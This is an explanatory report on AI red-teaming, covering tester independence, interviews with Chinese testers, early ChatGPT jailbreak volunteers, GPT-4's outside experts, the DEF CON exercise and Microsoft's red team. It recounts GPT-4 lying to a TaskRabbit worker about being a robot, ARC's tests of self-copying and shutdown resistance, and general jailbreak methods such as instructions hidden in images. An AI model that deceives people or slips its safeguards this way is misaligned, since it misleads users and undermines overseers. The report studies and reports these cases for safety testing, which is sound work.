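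Singh and colleagues distinguish this financial independence, which auditors need, from the "independence of mind" that people expect of a red team. A red team is supposed to help its client, so an interest in the client's success doesn't disqualify it. But its testers may adopt the client's assumptions, or stay too remote to understand the organisation well enough to be useful. Micah Zenko, who has written a book on red teams, calls these two dangers "institutional capture and institutional irrelevance".

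One argument against separating testing from building is that outside testers lack information that builders have. Researchers at Google DeepMind used one language model to provoke offensive replies from another. They found that one offensive joke appeared hundreds of times in the second model's training data, and recommended removing it before any further training. An outsider could have got the model to tell the joke, but without the training data could only have guessed where it came from.

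Inside knowledge seems to matter less for finding a failure than for explaining or repairing it. With full access to a model, testers can use its weights to calculate which changes to an input will produce the output they want. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple techniques often work as well as these calculations, and sometimes better. Real attackers also tend to prefer simple methods. This is encouraging for outside testers, who can't see the weights of most commercial systems.

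Outsiders also tend to arrive late, a complaint Majumdar and colleagues make about AI red-teaming in general. But most of the practitioners Singh and colleagues interviewed thought red-teaming works best near the end, after other assessments but before release. One explained that by then everyone knows what the product is for and who will use it.

By then, however, many decisions are expensive to reverse. An auditor told Singh and colleagues that findings might contribute to further training of a finished model but would not justify retraining it from scratch, which costs millions of dollars. A policy expert concluded that OpenAI should properly address what red teamers found in GPT-4 before training GPT-5. On this view, late findings can still be useful if the developer treats them as early findings about the next model.

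### Seventeen testers in China

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, studied how red-teaming fits into the organisations that do it. They interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with those who did: five in-house red teamers, two people from outsourcing firms, three engineers who also worked as testers, one product manager, one outside expert and five university researchers. They also asked about the strain of the work, then coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

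Testing usually came late. Eleven interviewees described red-teaming that began only after the software was complete, and four described it beginning just before release. A serious finding at that point could mean expensive changes and a missed deadline, so managers had a reason to hope the testers would find nothing serious.

One tester worked on weather-forecasting software. His team broke into its systems and paused the sensors that supplied the AI with data. They also got the AI to produce false reports of weather disasters. At first the leadership found the reports amusing enough to use for publicity on social media. Once they understood the problem, they were furious and ordered the team to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said, referring to the defenders. He said the flaw was in the system's basic design and the defenders had no way to fix it.

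Another tester said that by the fifth day of an exercise, his boss had hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. The tester had also worked on a government project where six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers.

Both of these testers worked for outsourcing firms and had no part in building the software, yet they still came under pressure to test it leniently. The study therefore gives little reason to think that hiring outsiders is enough to make testing independent, at least when the people who want a good result can also end the test.

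The argument for fresh eyes has somewhat better support. One interviewee said that in-house testers know how their colleagues trained the model and look for the flaws this knowledge suggests, so they end up "getting into their defense trap and being less creative". This is the opinion of one university researcher, but practitioners told Singh and colleagues much the same. They said that testers with too little familiarity don't know where to look, while those with too much become complacent and keep returning to known types of failure.

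Newcomers can also end up with a narrow view if someone else decides what they test. The outside expert in the Chinese study, who tested a government chatbot, was given a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. A manager also told the testers to avoid any attack already documented online because the engineers would have fixed it, an assumption that was worth testing. At a social media company, four testers each monitored part of a keyword list and didn't discuss harms beyond it.

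Some interviewees did both jobs. An engineer who worked on an app for trying on clothes and make-up described days when her team divided up the attacks, ran them, and worked out where and how to fix the flaws they found. This is quick because the person who finds a flaw can start fixing it. The team still pushed back, and she said there was a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides.

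Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teams throughout development and drawing on research with users. Early involvement would make findings easier to act on, but it would also give testers more time to absorb the developers' assumptions, which Ren and colleagues also identify as a problem. One way to avoid this is to have in-house testers challenge the design while it is still easy to change, and have outsiders who have never seen it test the result.

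The study can't show how common any of this is. It covers one country and 17 people, whom the researchers found through social networks and other interviewees. More than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. The stories of angry leaders and bosses who hinted come only from the testers, who may have misread a hint or left out a good reason for stopping. The researchers also couldn't compare how many failures independent and less independent teams found. Still, the incentives the interviewees described exist wherever a company tests a product it is about to sell.

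### Who counts as a builder?

People who test models without building them can still contribute to later models. In an early study, Anthropic recruited several hundred crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and told them to "make the AI behave badly". The crowdworkers wrote the attacks and also judged whether the replies were harmful. Developers can use such conversations, including the crowdworkers' own words, to train later models.

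The crowdworkers supply training material, but it is a stretch to call them builders. Everyone whose writing ended up in the pre-training data also supplied material. The crowdworkers don't decide which conversations the developer will use, what the model should have said instead, or whether the new model is good enough to release.

Engineers who test a model they helped build are still builders. They remain responsible for the product while they attack it, and they may have to report that their own work is faulty. Their tests help catch errors early, but a customer or regulator who wants an independent opinion would have reason to discount the results, however skilled or honest the engineers are.

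Some researchers build tools for attacking models but don't build the models. One of the university researchers in the Chinese study used optimisation algorithms to generate attacks, with and without access to a model's internals. Microsoft's red team developed PyRIT, a free tool that automates parts of its testing. This work may require as much mathematics and programming as training a model does, but a researcher who publishes a new attack tool has no more power to change ChatGPT than a physician who notices a wrong dose in its answer.

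Someone with no technical skill can have a large part in building a model. A policy manager who can't program may decide which requests it should refuse, and engineers will train it accordingly. A better test of who counts as a builder is whether they can change the product or delay its release, and have to answer for the result. By this test, Microsoft's in-house red team mostly tests without building, even though its members work for the developer.

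Authority can also be divided among the builders. The pharmacy from the earlier example can rewrite its chatbot's instructions or take the chatbot offline, but it can't retrain the underlying model. The developer can retrain the model but may know nothing about the pharmacy's customers. An industry practitioner who trained models told Singh and colleagues that she could change a model's data and training objective but couldn't control how customers adapted it or where they used it. She thought that the people who knew how to reduce harm were often far from those with the power to do it. If a tester reports a failure to only one of the two companies, the report may reach people who can't fix the problem.

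### Judging a finished system

Singh and colleagues object that participants in public red-teaming events can judge a system but have no direct say in what the company builds. Organisers invite members of the public to type prompts and record bad answers only after a company has built the system. At a large event in August 2023, for example, participants tested models from eight developers for 21 kinds of failure that others had chosen in advance.

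Many developers would reply, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, that a language model is never really finished. Companies keep revising their models, and what the public finds in one model can help train the next. Testers' findings can also change a product, as they did with DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o.

These examples involve testers whom OpenAI selected, so they show less about what happens after a public event. Singh and colleagues also raise an objection that would apply even if developers used every finding. They compare the events to the buttons people use to report posts on social media. Both turn a person's concern into a labelled piece of data, and much of the original concern can get lost in the process. The company then decides what the label means and what to do about it.

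Not everyone thinks the public needs a larger role. A specialist in AI risk who had helped to organise a public event told Singh and colleagues that people don't care about the details of how companies design AI and "just want to be protected". This is probably true of many people, but they may still want a say in what a company builds, even if they don't want to help with the engineering.

The developers' reply is strongest when everyone agrees on what the product should do. If a chatbot gives a wrong dose, the tester and the company both want it to give the right one, and a good report may be all the influence the tester needs. The reply is much weaker when they disagree about the product itself. Someone who believes that a chatbot shouldn't act as a therapist can submit examples of bad therapy, and the company may use them to train a chatbot that is better at therapy.

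## Who tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the early days?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within hours people were posting screenshots of it answering requests it was supposed to refuse. Nobody had hired them, but since August OpenAI had been recruiting experts to test GPT-4, a more capable model it had not yet announced. In 2023 the company started taking applications from people who wanted to test its models, and more than 2,000 visitors to a hacker conference in Las Vegas tried to make chatbots fail.

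### The volunteers

Hocky and White (2025), in *Looking back and to the future after four-plus years of language in chemistry*, recall that having to request access, write software and pay for each query seemed to keep most people away from earlier models. ChatGPT was free and as easy to use as sending a text message. Anthropic had already paid crowdworkers to attack a language model, but now anyone could do it at home for fun.

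Some early testers knew a great deal about dangerous subjects. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes researchers who posted about their informal attempts to get hazardous information out of ChatGPT. Their results were rarely alarming in themselves, but they showed that people could trick the model into doing things its designers had tried to prevent.

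Inie and colleagues started interviewing the volunteers almost at once, in December 2022 and January 2023. They first approached the people who were posting most about jailbreaks on Twitter, Slack and Discord, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. They stopped at 28, when new interviews were adding little to their categories. The video calls averaged just under an hour. After the first call, the researchers asked people to share their screens and attack a model while thinking aloud, because concrete examples made the conversation much more productive.

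Several interviewees were research scientists or professors, and their employers included Microsoft, Google and the University of Toronto. Others included a penetration tester, a game designer, an artist, someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm, and a person who was not working. Eight had doctorates, two gave high school as their highest education, and one had dropped out of community college.

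Twenty-four of the 28 practitioners were men. The researchers suggest this may be because the activity involves tinkering, and earlier studies found that women expressed less interest in tinkering with technology. The sample may also have been more male than the community, since only four of the 12 practitioners they approached who were not men agreed to talk.

The interviewees also called the activity prompt injection, gaming, hacking, spellcasting and fairness evaluation. One answered with a picture of a skull-faced figure at a laboratory table, titled "Promptmancer". They most often compared the model to a fortress with walls and guards. Others talked about pushing it into a corner or bending it like a piece of material.

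The researchers chose the term "red teaming" because of the five traits listed near the start. Two of those traits, the lack of malice and the use of manual methods, are partly a result of how they chose interviewees. They looked for volunteers who shared jailbreaks openly, which would tend to exclude criminals, and they were interested in prompts written by hand. They also acknowledge that interviewees were unlikely to confess to breaking the law.

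There is better evidence that red-teaming was a team effort. One interviewee estimated that the whole scene was perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter, who reworked one another's ideas "exactly like improv". Another, who had collected examples in a blog post, worried that the researchers would credit him with other people's discoveries. Interviewees showed the alchemist's mindset when they tried to explain why their methods worked. Many couldn't, and one compared red-teaming to hacking at something with a machete.

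#### Why they did it

Most of the volunteers attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it. One described falling into a "trance state" of trial and error that could last an hour or two. Another couldn't get a fight scene between Tolkien's Tom Bombadil and Drax from the Marvel films, so he asked for a story in which they sat in the woods and discussed their feelings. It ended with manly hugs, which he found more entertaining than a fight. He also challenged friends and family to get forbidden answers from a model, such as instructions for raising the dead.

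Others were worried. One wanted to stop people believing that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had the technology under control, and thought that a model's safeguards would fail as soon as a clever opponent attacked them. Offensive language got most of the press coverage, but several were more concerned about misinformation, automated hacking and attacks on products built around a model. One interviewee had explained such an attack to somebody with a website that generated illustrated children's stories. When they tried it, the site produced pictures of beheadings.

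The interviews also turned up a failure that needed no attack. When a tester described some ordinary problems to a model meant for counselling, it suggested suicide. Inie and colleagues use cases like this to separate harms the user intends from unintended ones, and harms to the user from harms to others. These distinctions affect how serious a failure is. Someone who spends 20 messages goading a chatbot into an insult won't be very shocked by it, but a leak of private data after 20 messages is still serious.

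Careers and attention also motivated some testers. Some interviewees already worked on professional red teams, and one who didn't said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." Another had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song *Baby Got Back* in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result. This mixture of motives probably influenced what the volunteers tested. A funny or shocking answer is easy to share in a screenshot and attracts more attention than a slightly wrong drug dose, even though the wrong dose may do more harm.

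#### What they shared and what they lost

The volunteers exchanged finds on Twitter, Reddit, Discord, Slack and TikTok. Only one interviewee mentioned being criticised for publicising jailbreaks, and that was in a single comment. A member of one company's red team said the team had first tried an academic framework, then started over and done what Twitter users were doing. Developers, who urgently needed red teamers of their own at the time, also used collections that a few prolific volunteers had assembled.

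Most of the volunteers did not keep organised records of their prompts or the model's answers, though many thought they should. One described a jumble of notes, partly in his head, while another planned a spreadsheet to compare as many as 100 models. The typical record was a screenshot, which shows that a model gave an answer once, but not how many attempts it took. One interviewee complained that people would regenerate an answer 100 times, get 12 toxic ones and say that the model was 12% toxic.

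From the interviews, Inie and colleagues catalogued 35 techniques and sorted them into 12 strategies and five families:

- language strategies, which alter the form of a request
- rhetorical strategies, which resemble ways of persuading a person
- possible worlds, which rely on an imagined setting with different rules
- fictionalising, which uses genres and characters
- stratagems, which often draw on knowledge of how models work

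People outside the professional teams usually spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. During the study, interviewees saw attacks stop working from week to week, partly because they had published their methods and developers had responded. Still, one professional red teamer said he couldn't think of a time his team had failed to make a model misbehave.

Some volunteers disliked the effects of the fixes their testing prompted. Answers became blander, which one interviewee called "incurable LinkedIn brain". Another worried that if models rarely made things up, people would forget what an invented answer looked like and stop checking. These objections are reasonable, but they concern how developers fixed the models, and keeping the failures secret would not have led to better fixes.

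### The experts who tested GPT-4

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside testers that month. It released the model to the public in March 2023. Some of the experts had therefore been using GPT-4 for months while the volunteers were still getting to know ChatGPT, which then ran on the weaker GPT-3.5.

Accounts of the group's size differ. The system card refers to more than 50 experts, while the Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* says OpenAI recruited 41. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan Labenz, co-founder of the video-editing company Waymark, remembers only about 30 participants, half of whom were actively involved. He left the project in autumn 2022 and may have met only the early recruits. The system card's higher figure may include people OpenAI consulted in other ways.

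The experts' fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, economics, law, education and health care. OpenAI acknowledged that it had mostly chosen highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought this had probably influenced how the experts interpreted risks and probed the model's politics and values. The selection also favoured dangers that academics and AI companies were already discussing. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester, although Kenyan data labellers had helped make ChatGPT less toxic.

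Gollo was one of more than a dozen members of the group interviewed for *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023) in the Financial Times. The experts each spent 10 to 40 hours testing over several months, and most of those interviewed received about $100 an hour, which would come to between $1,000 and $4,000 in total. Labenz, whom the newspaper lists among its interviewees, was not paid. He says that nobody at OpenAI mentioned payment and that he never asked, though he worked 80 hours a week for two months. That is roughly 640 hours, or 16 times the top of the newspaper's range.

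Testers had several versions of GPT-4. An early version, which OpenAI calls GPT-4-early, followed instructions but had few safeguards, and later versions added more. Lauren Kahn, a security researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Gaulkin that she spent about 10 hours with the model, mostly on a version without the safety measures. This let her see how much it knew about obscure military subjects without first getting past its refusals.

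Microsoft learned about GPT-4 in October 2022 and ran its own tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, more than 20 Microsoft specialists in law, policy, security and other fields tried the raw model. Later, more than 50 tested Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product to use it. They worked in weekly rounds, gave their results to the teams measuring and reducing the risks, and kept finding new problems in the product even after the model had been tested. The testers hadn't trained GPT-4, but their employer had a large stake in its success.

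### What the experts found

Andrew White, a chemical engineer, made the best-known finding. He had been using early versions since September 2022, according to the University of Rochester's *Large language models could be the catalyst for a new era of chemistry* (2023). White told Murgia that he had got GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. He had connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found somewhere to have the compound made.

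The system card describes a similar test without naming the tester. The test started from a leukaemia drug to keep the demonstration harmless, and GPT-4 used several outside tools to find related chemicals for sale. The tester tried to order one. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address instead of a home address, but the package arrived at the tester's home anyway. OpenAI couldn't say whether the supplier knew that the buyer was a university researcher or had made a mistake.

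Murgia's article opens by saying that White used GPT-4 to suggest "an entirely new nerve agent", but the system card says that red teamers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. The added tools may explain the difference. Proposing a molecule is also much easier than engineering one that works, and neither account describes anyone making or testing White's compound.

OpenAI's testers put questions about nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. They found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. The system card doesn't give the number of questions or testers, and Gaulkin reports that there was no rigorous test of speed. GPT-4's answers were also often vague, impractical or wrong, especially the long ones. The finding is best read as an early warning that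 such models might save time for someone trying to make a weapon, because it doesn't show how much or for whom.

Kahn's view was mixed. She told Murgia that she hadn't expected such a detailed how-to when she asked about cyberattacks on military systems. She told Gaulkin that GPT-4 was another tool for malicious people who already existed, and that she "didn't think it was that scary". Both remarks could be true if GPT-4 explained things unusually well but revealed little that a determined person couldn't find elsewhere.

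OpenAI's contractors found that GPT-4 could explain some security flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. It was better at drafting deceptive emails if the tester supplied background on the target. These results apply only to a model from 2022, and the GPT-6 models described earlier are far better at breaking into networks.

Other testers looked at how the model treated people. Roya Pakzad, who researches technology and human rights, tested GPT-4 with prompts in English and Farsi. It invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English, and even its later versions stereotyped marginalised groups. Gollo told Murgia that at one point the model "acted like a white person talking to me" and gave prejudiced answers about particular groups. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, who is queer, tried to get the model to persuade him to undergo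 conversion therapy. It resisted, even when he posed as a religious person or someone from the American South.

Pakzad's comparison needed a tester who could read Farsi well enough to recognise an invented event, and Gollo noticed a tone that a tester in California might have missed. OpenAI had one African tester and few others from outside the West, so it probably missed other failures of this kind. The experts' high level of education would not have made up for this narrow range of backgrounds.

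### The TaskRabbit story

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, tested whether GPT-4 could act on its own. Its researchers connected the model to a program that let it run code, reason in writing and pass jobs to copies of itself. They then tested whether it could make money, set up copies of itself on other computers and make itself harder to shut down. GPT-4 could not do these things effectively. However, ARC didn't have the final version and couldn't train the model further for these tasks. OpenAI said ARC would need to test the final version, with that extra training, before anyone could reliably judge the released model.

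In a famous episode from these tests, GPT-4 was trying to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. It asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, where people hire others for small jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse. It then claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

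The Alignment Research Center's fuller account, *The TaskRabbit example*, makes GPT-4 look much less independent. The researchers told it to hire a human and gave it a TaskRabbit account and a false name. It had no working browser, so a researcher carried out its commands and typed back what was on the screen. When GPT-4's reasoning did not include asking the worker about the CAPTCHA, the researcher replaced that reasoning with a hint to do so. The CAPTCHA had expired by the time GPT-4 submitted the worker's last answer, and the researcher ended the test.

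The lie was still the model's own output, since nobody had told it to claim a disability. The episode is good evidence that a language model could deceive someone in pursuit of a task, but it does little to show that GPT-4 could have carried out the plan alone. The short version in the system card didn't mention the human help. ARC said it had allowed this help to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models, and that the excerpt had received more attention than it expected. In ARC's later tests, researchers no longer helped a model that got stuck.

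### What changed before the release

OpenAI says the experts' findings prompted further safety research and helped it decide which automated tests to build. It used these results to retrain the model, added programs to detect misuse, and removed some sexual content from the pre-training data. The system card prints pairs of answers from the early and final versions. In one pair, GPT-4-early offers suggestions when asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, and the final version refuses.

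Some of the pairs show little improvement. When a user asked for a program that would rate people's attractiveness by race and gender, the final version added a disclaimer but still wrote the program. OpenAI also warned that it had picked the examples to illustrate particular problems, so they don't show how often either version failed. Murgia wrote that White's findings allowed OpenAI to ensure that such results wouldn't appear after the release. OpenAI itself claimed only that it had reduced many risks, and said that many remained.

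Kahn and other security testers told Murgia that the model's answers had become considerably safer over the months, and many in the group thought OpenAI had assessed it rigorously. Sap said the company had done a "pretty darn good job" of removing overt toxicity.

During his testing, Labenz wrote a prompt that got GPT-4 to play a hacker and trick someone by message. He says it worked on every version until GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI introduced in November 2023. That model refused the original prompt but still did the same thing when he asked more subtly. He thought OpenAI could have fixed this with modest effort but had chosen to work on other things. His report had not been enough to get the problem fixed in more than a year, though OpenAI may have had other priorities that he couldn't see.

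### What the testers complained about

Labenz complained mainly that OpenAI hadn't organised the project well. Testers got little direction, coaching or feedback. Most had little skill in writing prompts, and he thought they underestimated GPT-4 because they didn't let it reason step by step before answering. He also found the first version "totally amoral". When he posed as someone who wanted to slow down AI, it suggested assassinating leading people in the field and named them. OpenAI later supplied a version that was supposed to refuse dangerous requests, but it still answered a question about killing as many people as possible.

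He told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4 because he expected it to do far more good than harm, but he also said the company didn't have the model under control. He asked whether OpenAI had set any conditions for the release and what it would do if it couldn't control a future model. The staff said they couldn't discuss this. After consulting friends in AI safety research, he spoke to a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but hadn't tried it.

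Another tester told OpenAI about these conversations, and the company removed Labenz from the red team for talking to people outside it. The board member, who had heard that he was indiscreet, then thanked him and said she would handle the matter internally. Labenz published this account in November 2023, just after the board dismissed Altman, and it does not include OpenAI's side. A company has an obvious reason to drop a tester who discusses an unreleased product with friends. But the board was responsible for overseeing the company, so a tester with serious doubts about safety had few better people to tell.

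Labenz later came to view OpenAI more favourably. When ChatGPT came out, he was reassured to find that the company was trying its safety training on a weaker model first. Despite the jailbreaks on the first day, ChatGPT's safeguards were much more effective than the ones he had tested. The volunteers, who were seeing ChatGPT's safeguards for the first time, tended to notice how easily they failed.

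Outsiders did help OpenAI think about the timing of the release, but as forecasters rather than testers. The company recruited people with good records in prediction contests and asked them how its choices might speed up a race between AI developers. They expected that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would slow the race. OpenAI reported this forecast in the document that accompanied the launch. It had already spent six months on safety work and testing, and it released the model without the extra delay.

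Aviv Ovadya, a tester from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thought that even a well-run red team would miss much of the problem. In *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*, McCarty Carino's interview with him for the radio programme Marketplace Tech, he pointed out that GPT-4 could damage things outside OpenAI's control, such as public trust. Repairing the model won't protect a newspaper or a court from large numbers of convincing fakes. Ovadya proposed "violet teaming", in which people use the same technology to build defences for the institutions at risk. They would get early access to the model so that they could start before its release. He also wanted paid assemblies of randomly chosen citizens to help decide what companies could release.

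Other testers objected that the product kept changing after they had finished. In March 2023 OpenAI launched plug-ins, which let ChatGPT use outside services such as travel and shopping sites. The company said it had tested them beforehand, but Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wanted much more robust tests before chatbots could act on the internet. Heather Frase of Georgetown University, who had tested whether GPT-4 could help with crimes, told Murgia that systems behave differently once people are using them. She suggested a public register of incidents, like those for consumer fraud. Her argument is hard to answer, since 50 people could not anticipate what millions of users would do.

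### A wider circle in 2023

In September 2023 OpenAI announced a Red Teaming Network and invited applications until 1 December. The company would keep a list of people and call on them when a project suited their expertise, instead of assembling a new group for each major release. Applicants didn't need experience with AI. Members might work as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI would pay them for its projects, many of which required confidentiality agreements.

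The network dealt with some weaknesses in the GPT-4 exercise. OpenAI asked for a wider range of subjects, including linguistics, child safety and anthropology, and for people from more parts of the world. In 2024, the outside testers for GPT-4o came from 29 countries. But the company still chose the testers and the projects, and membership didn't give anyone a say in whether to release a model. Labenz would have had a clearer way to become a tester and a better chance of being paid, but he would have had no more right to an answer from OpenAI than before.

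Anthropic was also working more closely with specialists. It spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts over six months in 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum. It taught them how to jailbreak its models and gave them a secure interface without the monitoring applied to the public. This was a sensible response to a problem Labenz had described at OpenAI, where subject experts didn't necessarily know how to get the most out of a model.

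The largest public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. AI Village, a group that runs events there, organised it with the non-profits Humane Intelligence and SeedAI, and the White House supported it. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied models. The organisers brought in students, many from community colleges, to join the conference's usual visitors.

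Participants queued for a laptop and had 50 minutes to attempt some of the 21 challenges. Challenges included extracting a hidden credit card number from a model, getting it to give false information about a place, and persuading it to do bad arithmetic. One student got a model to agree that nine plus ten equals 21. The laptops didn't show which company's model was answering. When participants thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation, and judges decided whether to award points.

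In a report published the following year, the organisers counted 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 2,702 accepted failures. Each person had about eight conversations on average, and judges accepted a failure in roughly 15% of conversations. Because participants were trying to make the models fail, this isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use. It is also an imperfect measure of the models' resistance, since beginners and experienced hackers had the same 50 minutes, and some of them probably abandoned conversations that weren't working.

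### Volunteers, experts and the conference public

| | Volunteers, late 2022 | GPT-4's outside experts | DEF CON participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Whatever interested them | Areas that OpenAI thought risky, with some freedom within them | 21 set challenges |
| Access | Mostly public products, for as long as they liked | Several unreleased versions, some with few safeguards | Unnamed models from eight companies, for 50 minutes at a time |
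| Pay | Usually none | About $100 an hour for most of those interviewed | None, apart from prizes for top scorers |
| Influence | Publicity, which often led to quick repairs | Private reports before the release | Data for the companies and a public report |

Access made the greatest difference to what each group could find. White's and Kahn's tests depended on versions that answered dangerous questions freely. A volunteer who asked ChatGPT the same things would mostly have learned how well it refused. But the volunteers were testing what the public used, with its safeguards in place, and they could retry an attack the day after OpenAI changed something. A DEF CON participant had neither advantage and might spend much of a session learning how the challenges worked.

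Choosing their own targets helped the volunteers find kinds of attack that nobody had listed, but it also left nobody responsible for covering dull subjects or asking the same question in Farsi. OpenAI could assign someone to nuclear risks even if the subject was dull. At DEF CON, the set challenges made it possible to judge thousands of submissions by common rules, but a participant would earn no points for noticing an unrelated problem.

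Higher pay doesn't seem to have brought more influence. The experts earned the most and could report failures before the public saw them, but they depended on OpenAI to act, and Labenz lost his access when he took his concerns elsewhere. The volunteers had no contract to lose. If one of them posted an embarrassing answer on Twitter, OpenAI had to consider that journalists and customers might see it by the afternoon, and other people could immediately check whether the company had fixed it. This gave the volunteers considerable influence over failures that looked bad in a screenshot, but much less over those Pakzad found, which took two languages and many comparisons to notice.

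## Who does the testing now?

Most people who attacked ChatGPT in its first weeks did so in their spare time. By 2026, large AI companies had permanent red teams, smaller firms sold testing as a service, and government institutes in Britain and the United States examined some models before the public could use them. Volunteers still look for failures, but they usually get access to a model only after paid testers have examined it.

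The table describes the main kinds of tester. They overlap, since a professor may take paid work from a developer, and a company may test other people's models as well as its own.

| Tester | Who pays | Access | What they look for | Who gets the results | Usual background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house red team | The company that owns the product | Any version, before or after release | Security flaws and harmful behaviour in the company's products | Product teams and managers | Security, machine learning, safety policy |
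| Contractors from data companies | The developer, through the data company | Set tasks, sometimes on an unreleased model | Answers that break the developer's rules, or whatever the task specifies | The data company and its client | Anything from general education to a doctorate |
| Subject experts hired for a campaign | The developer, though some work unpaid | Early versions for a fixed period | Dangerous or wrong answers in their own field | The developer's red team | Medicine, biology, law, languages |
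| Academics | Universities, grants, gifts from companies | Mostly public products and open-weight models | New weaknesses and unanswered research questions | Other researchers and the public | Mostly computer science, some social science |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Unreleased versions, if the developer agrees | Threats to national security, and models that escape control | The government and the developer, often also the public | Machine learning, cybersecurity, weapons-related sciences |
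| Non-profit evaluators | Mainly donors | Unreleased versions, for days or weeks | Ability to act alone, deception, help with biological weapons | The developer and, usually, the public | Machine learning or a specialist science |
| Commercial evaluators | Mainly developers | Unreleased versions, for an agreed period | Whatever the client needs tested, often cybersecurity | The client, which may publish a summary | Security research |
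| Volunteers | Nobody, apart from prizes | Public products | Whatever interests them | Social media, or the developer | Anything |

A small company that can't afford its own red team may hire a specialist firm. Larger companies increasingly outsource some of the work to data companies, often overseas. Nobody planned this division of labour, and Gillespie and colleagues expect some of these arrangements to disappear and others to become standard practice.

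### Microsoft's red team

Microsoft's AI Red Team grew out of older security teams at the company. At first it looked mainly for conventional security flaws and for ways to fool earlier kinds of machine-learning model. As Microsoft built language models into its products, the team spent more of its time on failures such as bias and harmful content. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it had completed more than 80 operations by October 2024, some on models alone and others on finished products.

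Microsoft's AI red team includes people who aren't hackers. The head of its safety testing began her career as a national security consultant to agencies such as the FBI, according to the speaker notes for RAISE's *How Microsoft Blends Safety and Security in AI Red Teaming*. She then worked at Microsoft on personnel data and on making money from virtual reality. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI helps the team define categories of harm, and other teams run the standard benchmarks.

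The team plans an operation by starting with the possible damage and working backwards to how someone might cause it. It considers what the system can do and where people will use it. For example, disguising a request in an elaborate code is of little use if the model is too small to decode it. A system that summarises patients' records needs different tests from one that helps people write stories, even if both use the same model.

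Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five operations in detail:

- A model that accepts pictures usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when the instructions appeared as writing in a picture.
- The team connected a language model to speech software and showed how it could be used to run a scam by voice, without a human operator.
- Testers played users in distress, including someone who had been bereaved and someone who was thinking about self-harm.
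- An image generator received prompts about people such as secretaries and bosses, with no gender specified. The team generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the genders by hand.
- A video-processing product contained an outdated component, so an attacker could upload a specially made file and possibly reach the company's internal systems.

The last flaw was an ordinary software problem that a tester who only talked to the model would have missed. In the tests with distressed users and the image generator, the testers assumed a user who meant no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker works to get it, yet most AI safety researchers assume an attacker.

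Several of the paper's eight lessons concern what people can do that software can't. The team's tool PyRIT can send many variations of an attack and make simple judgments about the replies, such as whether one contains hate speech. Language models assess answers about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons less reliably, so the team brings in specialists. People also have to decide whether a reply would feel cold or upsetting to a grieving user. The team was writing guidelines for such cases with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine.

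Testing in different languages is also difficult. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, the refusals worked surprisingly well in all four, although post-training had been only in English. All four languages have plenty of written material online, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say the result may not hold for languages with less. They say testers would also need to rethink what counts as harm in other cultures.

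The paper is a company's account of its own work, and the company chose which five cases to publish. The cases show the range of the team's testing better than its effectiveness, since the paper doesn't compare what the team found with what it missed.

Microsoft's team also tests models from outside the company. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, it spent several weeks testing versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 with more than 70 experts before the launch in August 2025. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, so it had a stake in the result, as it did with GPT-4.

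### The External Red Team Alliance

Bullwinkel and colleagues ended their paper by asking how Microsoft could draw on people from more backgrounds. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced the External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA. The company said no single internal team could fully supply the specialist knowledge, languages and regional understanding needed for the riskiest failures.

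EXTRA has two parts. The first gives money to 18 university laboratories on six continents. Some study how people can attack or misuse AI systems, and others study how the same systems could help defenders. The gifts are unrestricted, so Microsoft doesn't choose the research questions or require a product in return. Pistorius (2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000 for a laboratory led by Emily Tseng, who works on the social side of AI safety. NYU (2026) reports receiving the same amount for a group that studies the long-term risks of very capable language models. If each of the 18 laboratories received $25,000, the total was $450,000.

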